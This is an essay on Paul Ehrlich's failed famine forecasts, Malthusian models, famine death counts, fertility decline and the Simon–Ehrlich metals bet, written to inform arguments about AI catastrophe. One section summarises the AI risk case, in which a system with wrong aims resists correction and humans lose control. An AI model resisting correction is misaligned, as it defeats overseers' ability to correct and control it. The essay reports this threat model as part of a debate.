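# Failed Famine Predictions, the Green Revolution and the Debate over AI Catastrophe

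## What is the argument about, and what background does it need?

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not occur, harvests rose, and the world's population kept growing. Ehrlich became the stock example of a scientist who wrongly predicted disaster. He died in March 2026, and Kovarik (2026) recalls in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that detractors called him a "prophet of doom". People now cite his forecast in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower most of humanity. Skeptics reply that confident, well-educated people like Ehrlich have wrongly predicted mass death before.

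Two replies are common, and they contradict each other. Some people say that plant breeders, governments and farmers prevented the famine through the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice, with fertiliser and irrigation, in Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. (High-yield varieties turn extra fertiliser and water into grain, usually on a short stem that does not fall over.) Some historians say that no such famine was coming. The episode's implications for AI depend a good deal on which reply is right. The debate about food began long before Ehrlich.

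### Malthus's arithmetic

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, first published in 1798, the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus compared how fast population and food production could grow. He reasoned that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as the population of the United States had recently done. He thought farmers could not keep doubling their output. At best, they might increase it every 25 years by the amount the land produced at the start.

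| Years from the start | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Food | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Malthus put the population of Britain at about seven million, so a century of growth at these rates would bring 112 million people and food for 35 million. He did not expect the population ever to get that large, because something would have to hold it down long before the gap opened, and he mainly wanted to explain what that would be. He distinguished positive checks, which raise deaths, such as hunger, disease and war, from preventive checks, which lower births, chiefly late marriage. Famine was the last check, and would come only when the others had failed. The term "Malthusian argument" still refers to the claim that population tends to outgrow food supply until hunger, disease or fewer births check it.

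In 1798 Malthus held that every check on population growth came down to misery or vice. But in the preface to his second edition he recognised a check that was neither, which he called moral restraint, and wrote that he had tried to "soften some of the harshest conclusions" of the first. Davenport (2025), in *Was Malthus right?*, traces part of the change to the English censuses. The first, in 1801, found 8.7 million people in England, and later ones showed the population growing fast, to over 13 million by the time Malthus died in 1834. His theory left little room for such growth in a country that people had farmed for millennia, and he never clearly explained the growth.

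### How well the model fits the past

Economists have since reduced the argument to a few lines of algebra. In the version that Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set out, income per worker is

y = (AX / L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land, L the number of workers, and α a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker lowers the average. Parents spend a share γ of their income on children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so the number of surviving children per adult is

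n = γy / ρ

Population holds steady when each adult leaves exactly one successor (n = 1), which happens at an income of ρ/γ. Better technology leaves this income unchanged and raises the steady population, (γ/ρ)^(1/α) × AX, in proportion to A.

Suppose α is one half, income per person and population both start at 1, and an invention doubles A. Income jumps to 1.41. Parents can afford more children, so population grows to 1.41 and income falls to 1.19. A generation later, population is 1.68 and income is 1.09. Eventually population doubles and income returns to its starting level.

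Ashraf and Galor tested this against estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, using the time since a region's people took up farming as a proxy for technology. Regions with an earlier start or better land had denser populations in all three years, but the effect on income per head was not distinguishable from zero, and the estimated effects on income were roughly a tenth of those on density. Income figures for the period are too scarce to repeat the strictest check they ran on density, so the finding about living standards is weaker than the one about density. The economic historian Gregory Clark supports the same conclusion with a cruder calculation in *The Logic of the Malthusian*. He calculates that world population before 1800 grew so slowly that the average woman must have had 2.005 children who survived to adulthood, so something was keeping the number very close to two.

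The longest detailed evidence comes from England. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) plotted wages against population from 1250 onwards. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This Malthusian pattern is hard to explain in any other way. But the three researchers found the force behind it to be weak. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and before industrialisation a population reduced by plague took more than a century to recover half its losses. From about 1600 productivity began to grow slowly, which was enough to raise wages above what the same population size had previously allowed.

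Historians who dislike the model tend to object to its time scale. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a Roman historian's blog, grants that the conclusion follows from the premises given unlimited time. In practice, new techniques, new land and trade kept raising the ceiling before populations reached it, and world population never settled at a limit. Davenport adds that England's population stagnated between about 1650 and 1740 while real wages and towns grew, so a shortage of resources cannot have held it back. Famine in particular seems to have limited population less than Malthus thought. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, quoted in The New Republic's *The End of Hunger?*, cites "elementary demographic arithmetic" as evidence against famine as a severe corrective, since populations struck as often and as hard as Malthus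 supposed could not have grown at all.

The model therefore describes a slow pull on living standards in much of the world before about 1800. It gives no date for any catastrophe. In the equation for n, one of the model's two parts, richer parents have more children. Davenport points out that this relationship reversed during the twentieth century, when higher incomes became associated with lower birth rates.

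### Why the fear returned after 1945

That reversal was not yet clear in the decades after the Second World War, when death rates in poor countries fell well before birth rates did. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Growth Rates* puts annual growth at about 1.5% in 1950–51 and above 2% in the early 1960s, and attributes the rise to falling mortality. At 2% a year a population doubles in 35 years, not far from Malthus's 25. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the rate peaked in 1963, five years before Ehrlich's book, but few could have recognised the peak so soon. Then the monsoon failed in India. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Italy to the Department of State*, sent late in 1965, the US agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, warned President Lyndon Johnson that India's grain harvest would fall by at least 10 million tons from 88 million.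 Consumption would fall from 174 kilograms a head to 152, and he thought the prediction of "substantial starvation" was valid. The rains failed again in 1966. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, American diplomats reported that the second failure was even worse than the first across an area of 100 million people, and warned that India might disintegrate. Ehrlich visited Delhi that same year.

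### What an AI catastrophe warning claims

An AI catastrophe warning is a claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower most or all people. It is a claim about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, but nobody has a dependable method for giving such systems the aims their makers intend. A system with the wrong aims and enough ability could resist correction, and people might permanently lose control of it. Other versions of the argument concern people misusing AI, for instance to design a pandemic. As of late 2026, the people who issue such warnings include several founders of modern machine learning, many AI safety researchers, and heads of the companies that build the most capable systems.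 Some of these people signed a one-sentence public statement in 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Doubters include other prominent machine-learning researchers, economists, technology investors who fear that alarm will lead to bad regulation, and critics who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. Estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe range from well under 1% to near certainty.

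People who cite Ehrlich in the debate over AI catastrophe are arguing from past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of a new one, and a base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that set. If one of twenty comparable warnings of mass death had come true, the base rate would be 5%. The rate depends on which warnings count as comparable. Warnings about food, warnings by scientists and warnings about new technologies are different sets, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in each. The rate also depends on what counts as a warning that came true, which is harder to decide for the famine of the 1970s than it seems.

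### Three readings of the missing famine

The political scientist Roger Pielke (2025) argues in *The Global Population Crisis that Never Was* that the famine forecasts were a false alarm, meaning that the predicted famine would not have come even if nobody had acted. On his account, Johnson talked up a world food crisis in 1965 because Congress was resisting his plans for food aid, while Indian officials replied that their country had no famine. When Johnson met Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in March 1966, the two governments agreed on a story that would look grave in Washington without causing panic in India. Pielke argues that India then escaped mass famine mainly by growing more food and distributing it better, well before the new varieties were in wide use. His account of the politics is credible, but it does not explain away the drought. Freeman marked his estimate for the president's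 eyes only, so it is hard to see it as part of a public performance, although a sincere estimate can still be too gloomy.

Kovarik gives the more familiar account, in which the famine was an averted danger, meaning that it would have happened if nobody had acted. He mainly credits the Green Revolution with preventing it. Swaminomics' *Drought not a big calamity in India anymore*, an Indian commentator's column, also says that India came close to mass starvation in the mid-1960s, but credits American grain shipments. Deciding whether the famine was a false alarm or an averted danger requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without one factor, such as the new crops or the food aid, and nobody can observe that directly.

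The averted-danger reading reflects better on the people who gave the warning, but only if their forecast was conditional. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if people do or fail to do something, so preventing the disaster doesn't refute it. Prevention does falsify a flat forecast, which has no such condition. Ehrlich made both kinds. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he told readers that his scenarios were only possibilities, but also that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. A forecast is self-defeating only if it fails because people believed it and acted on it, and Ehrlich's book can hardly have prompted the crop breeding for which the agronomist Norman Borlaug received the Nobel Peace Prize only two years later.

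Other scholars think the forecasters misdescribed the danger, because famine comes from politics and poverty more than from the total supply of food. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case that people starve when they lose the means to grow or buy food, which can happen even when the country has enough. Ó Gráda (2007), in *Making Famine History*, concludes that war and totalitarianism caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century than overpopulation and economic backwardness did. China's Great Leap Forward, a forced reorganisation of farming and industry, raised the death rate so sharply that world population growth dipped in 1959–60. Historians usually measure a famine's toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Famines did strike in the 1970s, in places including Bangladesh, Cambodia and parts of Africa. Smithsonian magazine cites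 a count of four to five million starvation deaths in that decade, most of them due to war. Davenport notes that even Malthus, who opposed the English poor laws, admitted that this early form of public welfare had helped to prevent famine.

The comparison with AI depends heavily on which of the three readings is right. Someone working out a base rate should count false alarms as failures but not averted dangers, because a disaster that people prevented looks, from a distance, just like one that was never coming. If the forecasters mistook the cause, the case bears less on whether to believe in a danger than on whether those who warn of it understand how it would cause harm. The three readings can also be true of different places and different people. Grain shipments may have saved lives in India in 1966 even if the hundreds of millions whom Ehrlich expected to die were never at risk.

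## What did Ehrlich and his contemporaries predict, and what happened?

Ehrlich (1968) began *The Population Bomb* with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in famines in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and wrote that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He then added that dramatic efforts to grow more food could save many lives, but would be a "stay of execution" without population control.

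Most of this passage is an unconditional forecast. The phrase "any crash programs" covers every response a government might have started in 1968, so Ehrlich was predicting mass famine whether or not people acted. He ought to have allowed for work already under way, such as the breeding of new wheat and rice, even though the word "now" could be read literally to exclude programs begun years earlier. His sentence about the death rate makes no such exclusion. The passage is conditional only about how many people could be saved at the margin, and for how long. In a revised edition of 1971 Ehrlich extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s, so it is fair to test him on both decades.

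Others had raised the alarm before Ehrlich. The title of his book came from a pamphlet by the Hugh Moore Fund, an American campaign against population growth that had already distributed more than two million copies. According to Smithsonian magazine, readers at first ignored the book. Its printing history supports this, since Ballantine Books printed it three times in 1968 and seven times in 1969.

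### Scenarios, interviews and speeches

The book's second chapter contains three scenarios, short imaginary histories of the coming years. The first opens in 1972 with a war in Thailand. Paleo-Future's *The Population Bomb* (2007), a blog post with extracts from a 1970 copy, quotes Ehrlich's disclaimer that none of the scenarios "will come true as stated". He meant them to illustrate "the kinds of disasters that will occur". He was therefore not predicting a war in Thailand, but "will occur" restates, in general terms, his unqualified forecast of famine.

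Critics often conflate the scenarios, the opening and Ehrlich's later remarks. For example, a retrospective carried by the Pulitzer Center includes 65 million American deaths in the forecast for the 1970s, but that figure comes from a piece of fiction about the 1980s.

| Statement | Where it appeared | What kind of statement it was |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Opening of *The Population Bomb*, May 1968 | Flat forecast |
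| 65 million Americans die, among 4 billion people worldwide, in the 1980s | "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", *The Progressive*, April 1970 | Imaginary history, told from the year 2000 |
| 100 to 200 million people a year starve over the next ten years | Interview in *Mademoiselle*, April 1970 | Flat forecast |
| "The end will come" within 15 years | Television interview, 1970 | Flat forecast, vague about what would count |
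| "Even money" that England will not exist in 2000 | Speech to British biologists, reported in *New Scientist*, September 1971 (some accounts date the speech to 1969) | A probability of one half |

The *Mademoiselle* figure is by far the worst of these. It implies one to two billion deaths by starvation in a decade, at a time when about 50 million people a year died from all causes. Ehrlich gave it in an interview as what he expected to happen, not as a fictional scenario. The remark about England is more famous but weaker evidence against him. Even odds were a very strange estimate of England's chances, but someone certain that England would survive gave that outcome only twice the probability he did.

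### The Paddocks and the official projections

The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* a year before Ehrlich's book. They argued that population growth and stagnant farming in poor countries were bound to cause famine, which they predicted for 1975. They also discussed which countries should receive American grain when there was no longer enough for all.

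The Paddocks based their book on projections by the US Department of Agriculture, according to a 1970s press review in the LLILAS Benson collection at the University of Texas. The department had compared the cheap or free grain that poor countries would need with the amount the United States could spare, and projected that need would overtake supply in 1984. The Paddocks moved the date up to 1975. Ehrlich praised their book in his own, so the two forecasts should not count as independent warnings.

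Others studying the same problem were less alarmed. Resources' *Fighting Hunger*, a magazine article on the events of 1967, reported a new study's conclusion that by 1980 the rich countries' spare capacity would more than cover the poor countries' import needs, even if poor countries did no better at growing grain than before. Meanwhile, American farmers had sharply increased their wheat production at their government's request. The study's forecast was better than Ehrlich's and was available several months before his book came out.

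The novelist C. P. Snow predicted in 1968 that millions of people in poor countries would starve, perhaps in ten years, while the rich watched on television. Events came close to his prediction.

For a while the Paddocks looked right too. Harvests failed in several regions in 1972, world grain prices more than doubled, and Bangladesh had a famine in 1974. But prices fell back later in the decade, and the general collapse the Paddocks expected did not follow.

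### How many people died

The World Peace Foundation, an institute at Tufts University, keeps a catalogue of famines since 1870 that killed an estimated 100,000 people or more (*Historic Famines*, 2025). The website Our World in Data used to compile its own list, with low and high estimates. It now labels that list outdated and relies on the Foundation's figures (Our World in Data, 2017), but the old ranges still give an idea of how uncertain the numbers are.

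| Famine | Older range (Our World in Data) | Current figure (World Peace Foundation) | Causes the Foundation lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Biafra), 1968–70 | 500,000–1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | Blockade, war, displacement |
| Sahel, 1969–74 | 0–101,000 | 101,000 | Drought, economic marginalisation |
| India (Maharashtra), 1972–73 | 130,000 | Not listed | – |
| Ethiopia, 1972–75 | 200,000–500,000 | 200,000 | Drought, feudalism, failure of relief |
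| Bangladesh, 1974 | 500,000–1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | Floods, legacy of civil war, US cut-off of food aid |
| China (Henan), 1975 | Not listed | 230,000 | Floods, failure of relief |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1,210,000–2,000,000 | 1,210,000 | Khmer Rouge policies |
| East Timor, 1975–79 | Not listed | 103,000 | Indonesian counterinsurgency |
| Mozambique, 1981–85 | 100,000 | 300,000 | Counterinsurgency, pillage, drought |
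| Ethiopia, 1983–85 | 590,000–1,000,000 | 800,000 | Drought, counterinsurgency, forced resettlement |
| Sudan (Darfur, Kordofan), 1984–85 | 240,000–250,000 | 240,000 | Drought, economic policy, failure of relief |
| Sudan (south), 1987–88 | 100,000–250,000 | 250,000 | War |

Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) uses the Foundation's catalogue and spreads the deaths in most famines evenly over their duration. This gives about 3.8 million deaths for the 1970s and about 1.6 million for the 1980s. Using the higher figure wherever the two lists differ, and adding the smaller famines, raises the 1970s total to about five million. Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, so his prediction was too high by a factor of at least forty.

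Records of famine deaths from this period are poor. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a "remarkable lapse" in studies of famine mortality between the 1960s and the 1990s, above all in Africa, where the methods were sometimes worse than those of a century earlier. But if the records had missed enough deaths to make Ehrlich's prediction correct, those deaths would show up in the world death rate. Two hundred million extra deaths over ten years would have made that rate about five deaths per thousand people higher in each of those years. Ehrlich thought nothing could stop the rate from rising in the 1970s, but United Nations estimates show that it fell from roughly 13 per thousand in the late 1960s to between 10 and 11 by 1980.

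India, where Ehrlich and the Paddocks expected some of the worst famines, had a severe drought in the western state of Maharashtra in 1972–73. The state government ran public works that employed as many as five million people at their peak. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes a disagreement over how many people died. The economist Jean Drèze found that mortality rose only marginally, if at all, and concluded that the authorities had averted a famine. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna corrected the figures for unregistered deaths and estimated that 130,000 people had died. *Famines* leaves the earlier drought in Bihar, in 1966–67, out of its list because the death toll is so uncertain. People did die, but even the highest of these estimates is far below the forecast.

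### Why the fall since the 1960s is misleading

Famine has become much less deadly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts deaths in great famines at about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than nine million between 1970 and 2022. Our World in Data (2025) notes that tolls above ten million a decade were common as late as the 1960s. On a chart by decade, the drop coincides with the spread of high-yield wheat and rice across Asia, but the timing alone doesn't show that the new crops caused it.

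But the 1960s total comes almost entirely from one famine in China, which most historians date to 1959–61 and the World Peace Foundation to 1958–62. Estimates of the death toll range from 15 million, the low figure in the older list, to the Foundation's 36 million. The Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* explains how it happened. Officials forced peasants into communes and moved millions of farm workers to other labour. Local cadres, afraid of punishment, reported more grain than had been harvested. The state then took its share based on those reports, which often left villagers with nothing. The deaths stopped when the leadership reversed these policies, without the help of new seed.

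Outside China, the Foundation's list yields only about 900,000 famine deaths for the 1960s, nearly all of them in Biafra. By that count, famine deaths outside China roughly quadrupled in the 1970s, while the new crops were spreading. The increase is no reason to blame the crops, since most of it came from Bangladesh, soon after a war of independence, and from Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. The crops also don't deserve credit for the end of the Great Leap Forward. These death counts don't settle whether the crops prevented some other famine in the 1970s.

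Ehrlich and the Paddocks also knew very little about the Chinese famine, the deadliest in history, which had ended six years before *The Population Bomb* came out. The Chinese government concealed it, some Western observers accepted the denials, and demographers could not estimate the toll until China released data in the early 1980s. If Ehrlich and the Paddocks had known the scale of the famine, they might have worried more about governments and less about the amount of farmland.

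### The error about food

Ehrlich thought that food production in poor countries would keep falling behind their populations. He doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population grew by roughly 170 million between 1968 and 1980, and the country fed them, if often badly. The Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's food agency, estimates the food available to each person every day as follows:

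| Calories per person per day | 1964–66 | 1974–76 | 1984–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,358 | 2,435 | 2,655 |
| Developing countries | 2,054 | 2,152 | 2,450 |
| South Asia | 2,017 | 1,986 | 2,205 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,058 | 2,079 | 2,057 |

The world average for food per person rose in both decades. In South Asia, however, it was slightly lower in the mid-1970s than ten years earlier, and rose only after that. In sub-Saharan Africa it hardly changed in twenty years. Ehrlich was right that South Asia, the region he worried about most, would have little food to spare in the 1970s, but wrong to expect that mass starvation must follow.

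Bangladesh was crowded, poor and flooded in 1974, and its famine that year looked like a Malthusian disaster. Yet Our World in Data reports that food available per person did not drop significantly during the famine. The economist Martin Ravallion argues that the floods led traders and households to expect a shortage, so they bought and held rice, and the price rose beyond what labourers could pay. Ehrlich could not have predicted a famine of this kind by comparing the growth of the total food supply with that of the population. Nor could he have used that comparison to distinguish a poor country where the government hires five million drought victims from one where the government takes the harvest.

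### The error about births

He was also wrong about fertility. At the end of the 1960s, women worldwide had an average of about five children over their lifetimes. The United Nations estimates that the average fell to about 3.7 by 1980 and 2.7 by 2000, and it is now below 2.3. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* gives a steeper fall, from six in 1972 to 2.9 in about 2008, but those numbers fit the poorer countries better than the whole world. World population growth fell from about 2.3% a year at its 1963 peak to below 2% in the 1970s, and is about 0.9% today.

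This decline in fertility happened too late to explain why the famine never came, though people often cite it as the reason. World population was about 3.54 billion in 1968. If it had kept growing by 2.1% a year, it would have reached 4.54 billion in 1980, rather than the actual figure of about 4.44 billion. Slower growth therefore made the 1980 population only about 2% smaller. Ehrlich was roughly right about the population of the 1970s, and nearly all of his error about that decade was in predicting what would happen to those people. His error about fertility matters far more over a longer period. Growth of 2.1% a year would have produced nearly 12 billion people by 2026, compared with the 8.3 billion alive now.

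Researchers still dispute how much of the decline in fertility was due to family-planning programmes. The demographer John Bongaarts credited organised programmes with around two fifths of the fall in poor countries up to the late 1980s. The economist Lant Pritchett objected in 1994 that differences in the number of children women say they want account for about 90% of the difference in fertility between countries. On that view, contraceptives mostly help people have the number of children they already want, which depends on schooling, income and child survival.

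The one good experiment on family planning programmes began in 1977 in the Matlab district of Bangladesh, where health workers took contraceptives to women's homes in some villages and not in others. By the 1990s fertility was about 15% lower in the villages with home visits. Programmes can clearly reduce fertility, but it fell steeply in the comparison villages as well. In Brazil it fell by more than half without a national programme like those in Asia.

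Pritchett's finding is weaker than it looks, because a campaign may also change how many children people want. The Matlab result is hard to dismiss, but it comes from an unusually intensive service in one district. Both seem consistent with voluntary programmes having a modest effect, on top of a decline in fertility that would have happened anyway. Coercive programmes, in China and for a time in India, need separate treatment, and their harms are part of the history of how governments used the forecasts.

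According to the Monitor, Ehrlich attributed the decline to government-sponsored education, especially of women, along with new jobs for women, better access to contraception and the rising cost of large families. He thought the decline had not gone nearly far enough, and estimated that the world could sustain 1.5 to 2 billion people.

### Ehrlich's defence

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book without credit, answered their critics in a 2009 article, "The Population Bomb Revisited". They called the book's scenarios their biggest tactical error, because critics had treated these stories as predictions. They accepted that famines had been smaller than they expected and attributed this mainly to the Green Revolution, which had been more successful than many agricultural experts thought likely. But they maintained that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and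 hunger-related disease since 1968. They concluded that the book's most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

Their complaint about the scenarios is fair, but it does not apply to the opening page, which is not a scenario. Their appeal to expert opinion is partly fair. The Department of Agriculture had worried too, but some experts had published the opposite conclusion by the time the book appeared. Crediting the Green Revolution does not justify the forecast, because Ehrlich had written that no programme could succeed.

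The 2009 article's figure of 300 million deaths works out to about seven million a year over 41 years. That is not absurd if it includes every child whom malnutrition made too weak to survive measles or diarrhoea, but this is a far wider measure than direct starvation. Our World in Data puts deaths from too few calories or too little protein at almost half a million a year in the 1990s, and at less than half that more recently. People were also dying of hunger in the wider sense before 1968. In the book, Ehrlich estimated that at least 3.5 million people would starve that year, and called them "a mere handful" compared with the numbers who would be starving in a decade or so. Even if hunger had not worsened, 3.5 million deaths a year would have added up to more than 140 million by 2009. Ehrlich had predicted a sharp rise above the existing toll, but the 2009 article counts the existing toll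 as if it were that rise.

*Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), a hostile obituary in the Washington Examiner, quotes Ehrlich as saying in 2015 that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". It also claims that he "never explained his error", which is untrue, since the 2009 article contains an explanation. But he never concluded from the error that he should be less confident about his next forecast. His remaining defence was that the crisis had only been postponed, because modern farming depletes soils and groundwater and the climate is warming. Those dangers may well be serious, but they support a new forecast with a new date and don't make the old one correct.

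### The argument after his death

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). Writers immediately disagreed about him. Kovarik remembered a scientist who believed that researchers had a responsibility to speak out. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), the geographer Danny Dorling honoured him as a pioneer of the study of co-evolution, the way species such as butterflies and the plants they eat shape each other over time. But Dorling also thought that Ehrlich had overemphasised population growth at the expense of other causes, and that this had influenced oppressive policies.

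The dispute over Ehrlich resumed on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute that called him a visionary. Bolt (2026) attacked it in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, on the conservative site Townhall. Two days later, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas made a more careful case in the magazine The Argument. Her column, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026), objected that the tribute gave only one paragraph to the book that made him famous and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. PNAS has run similar tributes to Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman, and Demsas pointed out that other scientists have since checked and largely confirmed their work. She wanted Ehrlich's work held to the same test, and she wanted the tribute to mention the compulsory sterilisation he had supported in India.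 She did credit him with being specific, since vaguer predictions would have been harder to disprove.

Demsas's title overstates the case. Ehrlich's work on butterflies and plants has lasted, and he was roughly right about how many people would need food in the 1970s. But Demsas is right about the quotation marks. Ehrlich named a decade, a minimum number of deaths and a direction for the world death rate. His minimum was at least forty times too high, and he was wrong about the direction.

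## What did the Simon–Ehrlich wager test?

Ehrlich's critics usually mention a lost bet alongside his failed famine forecast. In 1980 he bet the American economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years, and in 1990 he lost and sent Simon a cheque. The result bears on why Ehrlich was wrong, but it is much narrower evidence than many people assume when they cite it against predictions of catastrophe in general.

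### Simon's theory

Simon agreed with Malthus and Ehrlich that more people with more money use more copper, and that miners exhaust the best ore. But he expected shortage to raise the price, and people to respond in ways that push it back down. *Luck or Insight* (Human Progress, 2020), by his admirers Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, lists four such responses: consuming less of the material, searching for new supplies, recycling, and inventing substitutes.

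Most economists would accept the argument up to this point. Simon went further and claimed that the price usually ends up lower than it was before the shortage, because the discoveries it prompts outlast it. A company that has learned to extract copper cheaply from poor ore keeps doing so when the price falls, and a telephone company that has switched to glass fibre does not go back to copper wire. He thought people want the service a material provides, such as carrying a message, rather than the material itself, so the tonnage in the ground sets no fixed limit. He also thought that a larger population contains more inventors, and that population growth therefore makes resources cheaper in the long run.

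In the Malthusian equation y = (AX / L)^α, adding workers (L) to the same land (X) lowers income per person (y) unless technology (A) improves. Simon in effect made A depend on L. If doubling the population more than doubles A, income per person rises as the population grows.

The theory gives no timetable for any of this. It holds only if prices can move freely and someone can profit from responding to them. Simon recognised the first condition and offered to bet only on materials whose prices governments did not control.

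### The terms and the payment

Simon issued his challenge in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. He offered to take the other side of Ehrlich's even-money bet that England would not survive. As a more practical alternative, he offered to stake $10,000 that raw materials would not cost more in the long run. Ehrlich could choose any material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich accepted with his colleagues John Holdren and John Harte, and Simon then reduced the stake to $1,000.

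The three scientists chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the basket cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The agreement would lapse if the United States was at war when it fell due. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) describes the arrangement as a short sale, in which Simon profited from a fall in the value of Ehrlich's portfolio. Simon risked more than his opponents, because the price of the metals could rise without limit but could not fall below zero.

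Over the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Accounts of the wager often misdescribe the $576 that Ehrlich paid Simon. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, says that the $1,000 basket had dropped by $576, which would be a fall of 58%. But Ritchie also reports that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, which averages to about a third. The 36% fall that Pooley and Tupy report fits these figures much better, provided that Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so a basket that kept pace with inflation would have cost about $1,580 in 1990. Subtracting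 the $576 leaves about $1,004, which is 36% less than $1,580. The basket therefore cost almost exactly as many dollars in 1990 as in 1980, and Simon won because most other things had become more expensive.

Some of the metals must therefore have risen in dollar terms, although several writers say that all five fell even before adjusting for inflation. Copper certainly rose, from about $1 a pound in 1980 to an average of $1.21 in 1990, according to MetalCharts, a price-data site. Nickel must have risen too, since it nearly kept up with inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88. Tungsten ore cost about $143 a unit in 1980, and The Northern Miner's *Metal Prices (January 01, 1990)* put it at $44 to $61 by December 1989. Chromium is less certain, because its price depends on which product is quoted. The usual figures for the wager show it falling from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, which would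 mean three metals fell and two rose.

Tin and tungsten account for around two thirds of Simon's winnings, but the fall in tin's price only partly supports his theory. High prices in the late 1970s led manufacturers to replace tin with aluminium and plastic in packaging. Prospectors found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and by the end of the 1980s Brazil was producing about a quarter of the world's tin. These changes matched the mechanism Simon had described almost exactly. But the price had also been artificially high, because the International Tin Council, a body set up by governments, held a large share of the metal off the market until it ran out of money in 1985. Tin then fell from $5.50 a pound to $2.50 in about five months. Simon had meant to leave out materials whose prices governments were trying to control, but tin was one of them, and it contributed more to his winnings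 than any other metal.

### Would Simon have won in other decades?

The starting date helped Simon. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, the last chapter of a history of the rivalry, Sabin (2013) points out that the bet began in 1980, after a decade of mostly rising metal prices, and that Simon might have lost with a different starting date. Several researchers have since rerun the bet from other years, with conflicting results.

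*Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) used US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, adjusted for consumer prices as in the wager. The three economists simulated buying an equal dollar amount of each metal in every possible starting year and selling the basket ten years later. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won 59.5% of bets that ran for 25 years. The actual wager covered one of the 15 worst decades for him. The economists concluded that Simon's win owed more to luck than to skill, and that nobody should use it as an argument against environmental regulation.

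Their result is weaker than it looks. A bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951, so the 99 windows contain only about eleven separate decades. Winning 61.6% of the windows is comparable to getting six or seven heads in eleven coin tosses. The average gain also depends heavily on the commodity boom of the 2000s. In the 2009 draft of *Luck or Skill*, which stopped a year earlier, the average was 10.5%. With the window from 1998 to 2008 included, it is more than two points higher. If nothing else in the data changed, Ehrlich would have more than tripled his money in that window.

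Betting on a basket also favours the buyer. Suppose one metal doubles in price and another halves. Someone who bet on each metal separately would win once and lose once. But $200 of each would now be worth $400 and $100, so the basket would have gained 25%. Prices that fluctuate without any trend therefore give Ehrlich's side a gain on average, so the 12.8% does not by itself indicate growing scarcity.

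This may partly explain why Our World in Data found a closer contest. Ritchie used the same source and inflation adjustment, but scored each metal separately and only over calendar decades, such as 1920 to 1930. Simon and Ehrlich each won about half the time.

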